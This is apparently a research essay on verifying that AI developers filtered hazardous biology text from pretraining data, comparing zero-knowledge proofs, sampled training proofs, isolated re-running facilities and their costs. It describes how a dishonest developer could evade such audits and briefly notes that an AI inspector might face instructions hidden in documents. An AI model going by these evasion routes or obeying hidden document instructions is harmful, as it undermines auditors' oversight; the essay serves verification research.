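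The auditor must choose the sample after the developer commits to the corpus, and must not let a developer that fails commit to a new corpus and try again. If each attempt has a 99 percent chance of being caught, a developer allowed 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of passing at least once.

Song's FlashProve-Next, a system for checking chatbot answers, has a mode in which the provider derives the sample from a hash of its own commitments. To keep the provider from cheating by retrying, Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and limits their total chance of success to 2⁻⁴⁰. For violations at a rate of one in a million, this standard would raise the sample from 4.6 million to 72 million documents and the cost to between $3,900 and $64,000. An auditor who supplies the randomness can use the smaller sample.

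FlashProve-Next also saves work by checking only random parts of each forward pass, weighted by how much computation they take. By default, it reliably catches a provider only if at least half of the computation is wrong. This is reasonable for a company that might run a cheaper model to save money, but it would not work for a hazard filter, because a developer could run the classifier correctly and falsify only the last calculation, which produces the score and takes almost no computation. An auditor can check a sample of documents, but each one needs a complete proof.

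### Training on something else

Even a filter proof that covers every document does not prove that the model was trained on the filtered corpus. O'Brien and colleagues released their training data, so a developer could honestly prove that it ran the filter on that corpus and then train its model on unfiltered text.

The natural remedy is to combine the filter proof with sampled proofs of training, using the same Merkle root for both. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would test the filter only on a random sample of documents. At the prices above, the developer could instead prove the filter on every document, which would stop it from hiding a few hazardous ones in the committed corpus.

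The developer could also commit to the tokens it uses at each step and prove that all of them come from the retained corpus. For a run like Beam's, these membership proofs would cost about $160,000, based on the earlier estimate of 63,000 GPU-hours. With them in place, the developer would have to falsify the step itself to train on an undeclared document, and only the step proofs could expose that.

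For a 405-billion-parameter model with a $100 million budget, the costs would be roughly as follows:

| Part of the combined design | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter proof | Every document | $0.7–$11 million |
| Membership proofs | Every step | About $0.2 million |
| Repeatable training and commitments | Every step | $2–$10 million |
| Step proofs | 1,000 random steps | $14 million |
| Total | | $17–$35 million |

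The price of the step proofs is based on the small batch in the published design, and it could be hundreds of times higher with realistic batches. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that training in 8-bit integers would allow a quick check of matrix products that floating-point rounding prevents, which could lower the price. No frontier developer currently does all of its pretraining in 8-bit integers.

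The combined design is much stronger than a filter proof alone against a developer that trains on undeclared text throughout the run. In a run of 100,000 steps, 1,000 full-step proofs would have a 99 percent chance of catching a developer that falsified about 460 steps. But if it falsified only three, as in the earlier example of the dual-use biology papers, the chance would be 3 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent would require proving 78 percent of all steps, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. Sampling therefore limits what the auditor can conclude about a small amount of hazardous text, even if the filter proof is complete.

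An extra check could make it harder for the developer to replace the whole model in a single step. An honest update moves each weight only slightly, while a model trained elsewhere would probably differ by much more in most weights. After every step, the auditor could pick 100 random weights, and the developer could prove that none had moved further than an honest update could move it. At 75 constraints per hash, these proofs would take less than 20 GPU-hours for the whole run, not counting hashing all the weights at every step. The developer would then have to spread the replacement over many falsified steps, which the sampled proofs are more likely to catch. The check wouldn't detect a few training steps on hazardous text if their updates were of ordinary size.

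A developer can prove the filter months after training if it has kept its documents and a commitment to them. It cannot decide to prove the training run afterward, because the auditor needs commitments that the developer made and network traffic that a tap recorded during each training step.

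## What secrecy adds to the cost

A cryptographic proof can spare an auditor the expense of repeating a computation, which requires succinctness, and can let a developer keep its data secret, which requires zero knowledge. For a filter, only the need for secrecy is strong. The filter run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 2,900 GPU-hours, or $7,200 at $2.50 an hour, so an auditor with a copy of the corpus could run it again. For 15 trillion tokens, a re-run at the same speed would take about 79,000 GPU-hours and cost about $200,000. Proving the same filter would cost an estimated $0.7 million to $11 million.

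The proofs might not save the auditor any work. Checking the classifier proofs for 15 trillion tokens would take the 1.2 million processor-core hours estimated earlier, which would cost about $48,000 at four cents per core-hour. Re-running the classifier on the same text would take about 1,100 GPU-hours and cost $2,700 if it ran as efficiently as O'Brien and colleagues' training did. Recursive composition would make checking cheap, but the developer would still have to produce the proofs.

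An auditor who re-runs the filter openly can also use the original floating-point classifier, try a larger one and read the borderline documents, but the developer has to trust the auditor with about 60 terabytes of text.

### Re-running in an isolated facility

The auditor can also re-run the filter without taking the text away. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an isolated environment on the developer's premises, designed for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Each party installs its own computer there. For a filter, the steps would be:

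1. The auditor sends in the hashes of the documents it wants to test, over a link that carries data only one way.
2. The developer loads the matching documents, and both computers check them against the hashes.
3. Both computers run the filter and compare their results.
4. If the results agree, the agreed output leaves the facility, such as the number of documents that fail the filter.

The auditor's computer could secretly send out text, so an optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything it sends. Equipment under the developer's control then converts the signal from light to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the shape or timing of the light. A malicious computer can still leak one bit to its owner by deliberately giving a wrong answer and causing a halt, so the two parties agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

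Both parties also have to trust the guards, the cabling and their inspections of the optical parts. The design is meant to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Running just the filter twice on all 15 trillion tokens would cost about $400,000, plus the cost of building and guarding the facility.

### What a proof reveals without masking

A succinct proof without zero knowledge can reveal a lot about the documents, even though the auditor never receives them. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is more than 8,000 times as large as the text, so its size does not limit how much of the text it could disclose.

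The matrix product used earlier to explain sumcheck shows where the leaks are. Let A hold numbers from a private document and B hold the classifier's weights. The developer sent the polynomial 40 + 18X + 2X² and later the values A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. Each of these numbers gives the auditor an equation about the private data. An auditor who suspects that the document is a particular web page can compute A(2, 4) for that page and compare the result with the 9 the developer sent. In a 31-bit field, a wrong guess would match only about once in two billion tries.

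*Sumcheck Implementation*, the documentation for the blockchain company Aztec's prover, identifies the same two leaks, one through the polynomials sent in each round and one through the values revealed at the end. The prover masks both with random numbers.

### Random masks and hiding commitments

The mask for the round polynomials comes from a 2019 system by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *Libra*. The developer picks a random polynomial of the same degree, say m(X) = 7 + 30X + 55X², commits to it and states that m(0) + m(1) = 2 modulo 97. The auditor picks a random multiplier, say 3. Instead of g(X), the developer then sends

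g(X) + 3·m(X) = 61 + 11X + 70X²

The values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, as the auditor expects, because the claimed sum was 3 and the mask adds 3·2. At X = 4 the masked polynomial equals 61. The developer opens the mask at that point, m(4) = 37, and the auditor subtracts 3·37 to get 47, as before. The auditor learns nothing about the document from the coefficients 61, 11 and 70, because the mask was random.

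A mask can be far smaller than the data, because it only has to cover the numbers the developer sends. Xie and colleagues show that 21 random coefficients are enough to mask the ten rounds of a 1,024-term sum. The developer needs 61 for a sum of a billion terms.

The developer masks the values revealed at the end in a different way, by adding a random multiple of r(1 − r) + s(1 − s) to A(r, s). This expression is zero whenever r and s are each 0 or 1, so the entries of the matrix stay the same. At the point (2, 4), it equals −14. With a random multiplier of 5, the developer reveals 9 − 70, which is 36 modulo 97, instead of 9.

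Hiding commitments can also protect the round polynomials. The developer sends a commitment to each polynomial's coefficients instead of the coefficients themselves, so the auditor can no longer check that the values at 0 and 1 have the right sum. The developer must then prove that these checks would have passed. a16z crypto's *Zero Knowledge*, part of the documentation for the zkVM Jolt, explains how. The developer writes the auditor's checks as a small set of constraints and adds a random multiple of a second, randomly generated solution to its real one. It then proves that the combined solution satisfies a slightly relaxed version of the constraints. The random solution works like a one-time pad, so the combination reveals nothing about the real solution. The auditor can combine the commitments in the same way without opening them, which ties the combined solution to the original proof.

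### The measured cost of masking

Making Jolt's proofs zero-knowledge added only about 3 kilobytes to their size and caused "essentially no increase in prover time", according to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*. The company develops Jolt, and the post gives no timings. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to proofs of neural network outputs and also describes the overhead as small.

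By contrast, proving that the computation is correct takes a lot of work. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* puts the overhead of a newer version of Jolt at roughly 10,000 times. That version does not yet include zero knowledge, so all of the overhead comes from proving correctness.

The overhead of masking is higher in Aztec's operation counts. For a computation with about a million rows, masking the round polynomials adds almost no field arithmetic and at most about 35 of the slower elliptic-curve operations. Masking the final values raises the degree of the round polynomials, so the developer has to evaluate each one at up to 18 points instead of 13. This is up to 38 percent more work in that part of the proof.

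Some designs make masking more expensive:

- Padding can double the work. In some versions of the proof system PLONK, as Mina Protocol's *A more efficient approach to zero knowledge for PLONK* explains, the prover pads polynomials to a power of two. A mask that pushes a polynomial just past 1,024 coefficients would then force the prover to pad it to 2,048.
- Many zkVMs become zero-knowledge only through wrapping, which means proving inside a second, zero-knowledge system that the first proof is valid. a16z crypto describes this as computationally costly and says that it often requires parameters generated from a secret.
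- Older systems put every message into a commitment and had the auditor do all the arithmetic on commitments. Xie and colleagues say that this made checking about 100 times slower.

FlashProve and Sable run at similar speeds even though only FlashProve is zero-knowledge, which also suggests that masking adds little. None of these measurements comes from a hazard filter. But even if masking added 40 percent to the cost of the whole filter proof, the estimate for 15 trillion tokens would rise only from $0.7–11 million to about $0.9–15 million. Secrecy raises the cost mainly by ruling out the $200,000 re-run.

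### Zero knowledge without succinctness

An auditor with enough computing power to repeat a filter run could probably also check a proof that takes as long to check as the filter takes to run. Giving up succinctness might therefore be acceptable, but the available measurements don't show that it would save the developer work. Xie and colleagues compared several zero-knowledge systems on a Merkle tree with 256 leaves. Their own system took 201 seconds to produce a proof and 0.71 seconds to check it. Checking time grows with the size of the computation in Ligero and Bulletproofs. Ligero took 400 seconds to produce a proof and 4 seconds to check it, while Bulletproofs took 2,555 seconds and 98 seconds. Garg and colleagues' proof for logistic regression, which also grows with the computation, had an overhead in the thousands. Newer designs may do better.

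If the proof is also interactive, it convinces only the auditor who takes part, because outsiders can't tell whether the auditor chose its questions at random or agreed on them with the developer.

The table compares the five arrangements for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What the parties have to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open re-running | The corpus and the filter | The auditor's discretion | About $0.2 million |
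| Isolated re-running | The agreed result | Guards, inspections and their own computers | About $0.4 million, plus the facility |
| Succinct proof without zero knowledge | The result and some facts about the text | The proof system, and the auditor's discretion | $0.7–11 million |
| Succinct zero-knowledge proof | The result | The proof system | $0.7–15 million |
| Interactive zero-knowledge proof, not succinct | The result | The proof system | Unknown, with more work for the auditor |

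### Lightweight proofs of inference

A developer can avoid most of the proving work if the auditor accepts a weaker guarantee. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, replace the proof with a spot check. The developer runs the model and commits to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree. The auditor then picks a random value in the output layer, and the developer opens it together with the values and weights that produced it. The auditor checks that

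aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

where aⱼ is the chosen value, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is the layer's nonlinear function. The auditor next picks one of the aᵢ at random and repeats the check, until it has followed a path back to the input.

For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a full proof on the same GPU. Checking took 12 milliseconds instead of zkLLM's 2.36 seconds, but the proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. The speedup of about 67,000 times may be overstated, because the commitment covers only 64 tokens and the paper doesn't give the length of zkLLM's input. Even so, committing to ModernBERT-Large's values for the 88 billion tokens in the Deep Ignorance estimate might take only about 500 GPU-hours.

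The spot check works best against a provider that secretly runs a different model, because that model's intermediate values don't fit the committed weights and the mismatch appears along almost any path. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge values that would fit, but none of the forgeries came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks on Llama-2-7B.

A developer that runs the right classifier but falsifies one value is much harder to catch. If a layer has N values, a single path finds the false one with a probability of at most 1/N. Suppose a hazard classifier's final score is a weighted sum of 1,024 numbers. The developer can change one of them until the document passes, then compute the score correctly from the altered list. One random path would reveal this about 0.1 percent of the time. If the developer did this for ten documents and the auditor checked one path for each,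 the auditor would catch at least one forgery about 1 percent of the time. To have a 99 percent chance of catching the forgery in a single document, the auditor would need to check about 4,700 paths. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that their guarantee extends to classifiers with two possible answers, because a cheater can only flip the answer, but this argument doesn't cover a developer that forges intermediate values.

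The spot check also isn't zero-knowledge, because it reveals weights and intermediate values. The values at the bottom of a path could identify words in the document. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving each opened path in zero knowledge, which should still take far less work than proving the whole computation, but they haven't built this.

### What a developer can hide

A developer can hide some parts of the computation and publish others. The number, size or timing of the proofs can still leak information about the hidden parts.

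| Hidden part | What the auditor may still learn |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The number of documents, their approximate lengths and how many needed the classifier |
| Blocklist and classifier weights | The approximate size of the filter, and its decision on any document the auditor already knows |
| Weights of the trained model | The number of parameters and the model's published test scores |
| Architecture | The approximate amount of computation |

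If each document had its own proof and the proofs followed the order of a known dataset, the sequence of document lengths could identify that dataset. The number of documents that needed the classifier also shows roughly how much biology text the corpus contains. The developer can hide both by shuffling the documents, packing them into batches of a fixed size, and adding some empty batches. It would then have to run the same checks on every batch, and so prove more computation.

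Benno and colleagues say proofs of inference may be able to hide even the architecture. If a filter were hidden this way, someone the auditor trusts would have to vet it, as with a secret blocklist.

### When each property matters

If the developer publishes its corpus, as O'Brien and colleagues did, anyone can re-run the filter, so nobody needs a proof of the filtering. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement doesn't need one either. In both cases, any proof about training still needs a commitment to the corpus.

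A proof for a single auditor who isn't allowed to see the text must be zero-knowledge, but it doesn't have to be succinct. If customers, foreign governments or the public also need to check the claim, the proof should be succinct and non-interactive as well, so each can check it with little computation and without the developer's help.

An ordinary zero-knowledge proof protects only the developer's secrets. An auditor that wants to keep its filter secret can't use one, because the developer has to know the filter to prove the result of running it. The two parties could instead use an isolated facility or multi-party computation.

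Succinctness matters much more for training, because repeating a run like Beam's would take about 4 million GPU-hours. Even then, an auditor with access to the data may not need a cryptographic proof. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training. Models temporarily overfit to text they have just seen, and the paper also uses this to help detect whether a particular document was in the training data.

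## Should governance research give these proofs priority?

A proof of data filtering deserves early but modest funding, because researchers could assemble a first version from existing parts and test it on a public corpus. A proof of a whole training run is a longer and riskier project. Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have mostly ranked zero-knowledge proofs below other methods because the proofs take so much computation. But they were judging proofs of training or of everyday model use, and some of their objections don't apply to proofs of filtering.

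### Where the pessimistic estimates came from

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for enforcing rules on large training runs, including rules about what the training data may contain. Shavit considered cryptographic proofs "nonviable" because they were too inefficient. Instead, chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory, and developers would keep a transcript of each run with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would check that the transcript could have produced the saved weights. Shavit's judgement was reasonable at the time, since the largest network in a proof of training that year had about 10 million parameters.

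In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledged rapid progress but estimated that proofs still took about 500,000 times as much compute as the original calculation. A footnote gives the arithmetic. The prover zkLLM needed 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and they assumed that this covered one token. Ordinary software on the same type of GPU generates 668 tokens per second, so the ratio is 803 × 668, or about 536,000.

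But the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* correctly reports. Dividing by 2,048 reduces the overhead to about 260. That figure is too low for a filter, because a GPU reads existing text much faster than it generates new text. zkLLM's overhead is about 8,000 when measured against the H100 training speed used earlier. At that rate, proving the Deep Ignorance classifier's work for a 405-billion-parameter model would take about half as much compute as training the model. Baker and colleagues were therefore right that the proofs of early 2025 took a lot of compute, though their estimate was far too high. With newer provers, the same proof would take 0.8 to 10 percent as much compute as training.

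Their estimate also concerns inference, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as an overhead for training and describe their own design's overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude lower. This comparison is misleading because their figure of 2 to 10 percent includes the slowdown of the training run but not the computation needed for the proofs, which would cover only a sample of the steps.

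Baker and colleagues also objected that existing proofs reveal the model's architecture. This matters to a developer that wants to prove facts about a secret model, but a hazard filter can use a public classifier, whose architecture is already known.

### What verification researchers prefer

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect each could eventually work on its own, but recommend combining several in case one fails.

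Not all of these methods would help check a claim about filtering. A power sensor can reveal an undeclared training run, but a run uses the same power whether or not its text includes a few weapons protocols. A chip's security features could let it sign a record that a certain filter ran on data with a certain hash, but the auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Sampled proofs would probably miss hazardous papers that someone had slipped into a few training steps, but a whistleblower could report them. Whistleblower programmes also need no new technology, though Baker and colleagues warn that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

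*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively ranks re-running computations in an isolated facility first and zero-knowledge proofs second. Cankaya wants a system that rival states could install on existing hardware within weeks or months, which favours components already on sale. Proofs would become the better choice if they matured, because the auditor's machines would then never handle the developer's secrets. Remaining obstacles include high overhead and the difficulty of reproducing a GPU's floating-point rounding inside a proof. A filter proof avoids the rounding problem if the developer defines the filter as an integer classifier from the start.

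Other proposals also rely on controlled access to secret data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a data centre that both sides have verified and can run computations without revealing private data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that trusted AI systems could read sensitive material and release only a harmless result. An AI inspector could judge what a document means, so it might catch a protocol that a small classifier misses. But it would have to resist any instructions a dishonest developer hid in the documents.

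The table compares published estimates of how long these options would take to develop.

| Option | Estimated time | Use for a filtering claim |
|---|---|---|
| Verified data centre and monitoring hardware | A few years, with serious effort | Re-running the filter on secret text |
| AI systems that inspect secret data | 1 to 4 years | Judging documents directly |
| Sampled proofs of pretraining | About 36 months to a usable prototype | Linking the filtered corpus to the model |
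| Custom verification chips | 6 to 10 years | Recording what the developer's chips ran |

The estimates for proofs and custom chips both come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favour proofs. Their 36-month schedule, counted from June 2026, would end in mid-2029. It also assumes that researchers can prove the exact gradients a GPU computes, which nobody has yet done for a full language model.

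*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to show that a data centre isn't running frontier training, based on a property that ordinary model use has and frontier training lacks. This could help enforce a pause, but it wouldn't show which documents a permitted training run used.

### Whether sampling makes a high overhead tolerable

A high overhead matters less if the auditor needs only a few proofs. For example, an auditor might want to confirm that a data centre is only answering users' prompts. If proving a token takes a million times as much compute as generating it, an operator that sets aside 0.1 percent of its compute for proofs can prove one token in a billion. If the auditor chooses the tokens at random, a dishonest operator could falsify about a billion tokens before it should expect to be caught. That is only a few gigabytes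 of text, which may be tolerable.

One objection is that each token depends on the text before it. If the average context is 10,000 tokens, proving one token requires proving the model's work on all 10,000. The same budget would then cover only one token in ten trillion.

The auditor can avoid most of this loss by sampling whole conversations, because newer systems prove a complete sequence at once. Xia and colleagues timed DeepProve on a model with 270 million parameters and a 64-token prompt. Proving a 32-token answer took 352 seconds. Proving a 512-token answer, which is 16 times as long, took less than four times as much time (1,319 seconds).

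The context objection is even weaker for a filter, because a classifier reads a whole document or a long chunk in one pass and gives it one score. But sparse sampling is much less useful for a filter. An auditor who samples one token in a billion from a corpus of 15 trillion checks 15,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens each, the 15,231 dual-use papers behind the Deep Ignorance blocklist would contain about 152 million tokens. The auditor would have about a 14 percent chance of picking a token from any of these papers if the developer had kept them all, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance if it had kept ten.

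*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly argues that sampling is useful with only a few hundred or a few thousand checks. For example, 300 checks without a fault give 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the records are false. But 1 percent of a corpus of 12.3 billion documents is 123 million documents. A handful of dangerous papers would probably go unnoticed unless the developer proved the filter on nearly the whole corpus, which requires a low proof overhead.

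Another objection is that a proof system may lack some of the constraints it needs, so that it accepts false statements. Such bugs are common in zkVMs, and they affect proofs of filtering as much as proofs of other computations. Xia and colleagues found a similar fault in a specialised prover, a refactored version of zkLLM's code, which still accepted a proof after someone had changed the model's weights. With such a bug, a developer could replace the hazard classifier with one that passes everything.

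Even a correct prover can't show that secret weights do useful work. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses weights that reduce a large model to a much smaller one without changing its architecture or parameter count, and the proof is still valid. An auditor can prevent the equivalent attack on a filter by requiring a classifier that independent experts have tested.

### Filters that rely on human judgement

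Some developers may want experts to decide borderline cases. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no zero-knowledge protocol works for all computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge or a laboratory test. Making provers faster would not remove this limit.

This is because a dishonest developer can choose a document, pretend that the expert approved it, and otherwise follow the honest procedure exactly. Its messages are then the same as those of an honest developer whose document the expert did approve. The auditor can tell the difference only by asking the expert about that document, which requires learning what the document is. The impossibility proof models the outside source's answers as random, so it doesn't rule out zero knowledge for every filter. For example, if experts follow a rule that a program can apply, the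 developer can prove the program's output instead.

Another solution is for the expert to sign each verdict together with the document it refers to. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature for every borderline document it kept. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for any outside source, using only standard hash functions. But the expert has to see the documents. The auditor also has to trust the expert to sign only genuine verdicts, so a signature from one of the developer's employees would add little.

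The Deep Ignorance filter doesn't have this problem, because it makes every decision with a blocklist and a fixed classifier.

### Reasons to start now

Proofs are most attractive where the parties can't agree on whose chips to trust. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect because it adds no circuits. A filter proof avoids this problem because the auditor can check it on their own computer. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoids it only partly, since the auditor would still need a network tap or a trusted network card to check training.

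An isolated facility also puts the developer's secrets at greater risk. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter there, because machines the auditor controls work directly on the secret data.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' main argument for urgency is that states can negotiate a credible agreement only if a way to verify it already exists. Their counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime and which Baker and colleagues describe as notoriously violated. This is a good reason to develop several verification methods early, but it doesn't show that proofs should come before the others. A filter proof could also be useful without a treaty, since a company that releases a model's weights could publish the proof voluntarily.

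Proving times are also falling quickly. Xia and colleagues list a 2026 prover from the company Attestable that takes 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion parameters. In 2024, zkLLM took 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion. Adjusted for model size, the newer system is about 50 times faster, although part of the gain comes from a newer GPU.

### Reasons to wait

The low cost estimates for a filter proof depend on the fastest provers, which nobody has yet used to prove a hazard classifier's work. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a 270-million-parameter model, which is somewhat smaller than ModernBERT-Large. Proving 1,024 tokens took 1,278 seconds on an A100 GPU and needed 260 gigabytes of the host computer's memory. At that speed, proving the classifier's work for a 15-trillion-token corpus would cost more than $2 billion, compared with the earlier estimate of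 $0.4 million to $4.6 million. A developer can choose a faster prover, but the conclusion depends heavily on a few recent systems.

Further speedups may also take a lot of engineering. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have made it faster, but some slowed it down, and the total proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also reviewed 20 hardware designs for faster proving and found that only three had been tested on machine learning. One of the 20 made sumcheck eight times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster, because committing to the data became the bottleneck.

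Many auditors don't need a proof. An auditor who is allowed to see the text can re-run the filter with less computation than a proof would take, and rival states may prefer to run the check in an isolated facility. Proofs matter mainly where neither option is acceptable or where many outsiders need to check the same claim.

The benefits of filtering itself are also uncertain. The filtered Deep Ignorance models were small and could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Baker and colleagues stress that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule reduces risk. Shavit points out that small training runs, including fine-tuning existing models, can also cause serious harm and are much harder to monitor. Someone could download a filtered model and train it on the removed papers, and the original developer's proof would still be valid.

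Finally, legal demand for such proofs is weak. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that developers might use proofs of training under the EU AI Act. But Article 51, the part of the Act that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues discuss, concerns compute. It sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, and regulators rely on developers to report their own totals. A regulator that wanted proof of filtering would first have to specify an acceptable filter.

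### What to fund first

Existing research agendas pay more attention to compute and hardware than to filtering. Baker and colleagues call for funding from government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US defence research agency, but their list of technical problems covers chips, taps and sensors, not zero-knowledge proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues offer 13 open problems as an agenda for other researchers and give compute limits as the immediate application. The 2026 Manifund grant for one of those three researchers also starts with compute limits. Cankaya lists proofs among several areas that need more work.

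A filter proof would make a good small project. O'Brien and colleagues have released their training data, so researchers could prove the Deep Ignorance filter on that corpus and check every result against an ordinary re-run. By the earlier estimates, proving the filter on the whole pretraining corpus would cost about $23,000 to $360,000 before adding zero knowledge, and a 1 percent sample would cost about $230 to $3,600. Most of the budget would go to engineers, who would have to join a zkVM to a classifier prover, make the result zero-knowledge and combine the proofs. A separate team should then try to forge a proof for a document that fails the filter.

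Before any of this works, developers can make a useful cryptographic commitment to their retained corpus. At 500 megabytes per second, a single processor core could hash 60 terabytes of text in about 33 hours. A developer that also keeps the documents can prove the filtering years later, when proofs take less computation or a regulator asks for one.

Proofs of whole training runs need a more cautious plan. Funders could first pay for the gradient test that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for a one-million-parameter transformer, and wait for its result before paying for network taps and a frontier-scale prototype.
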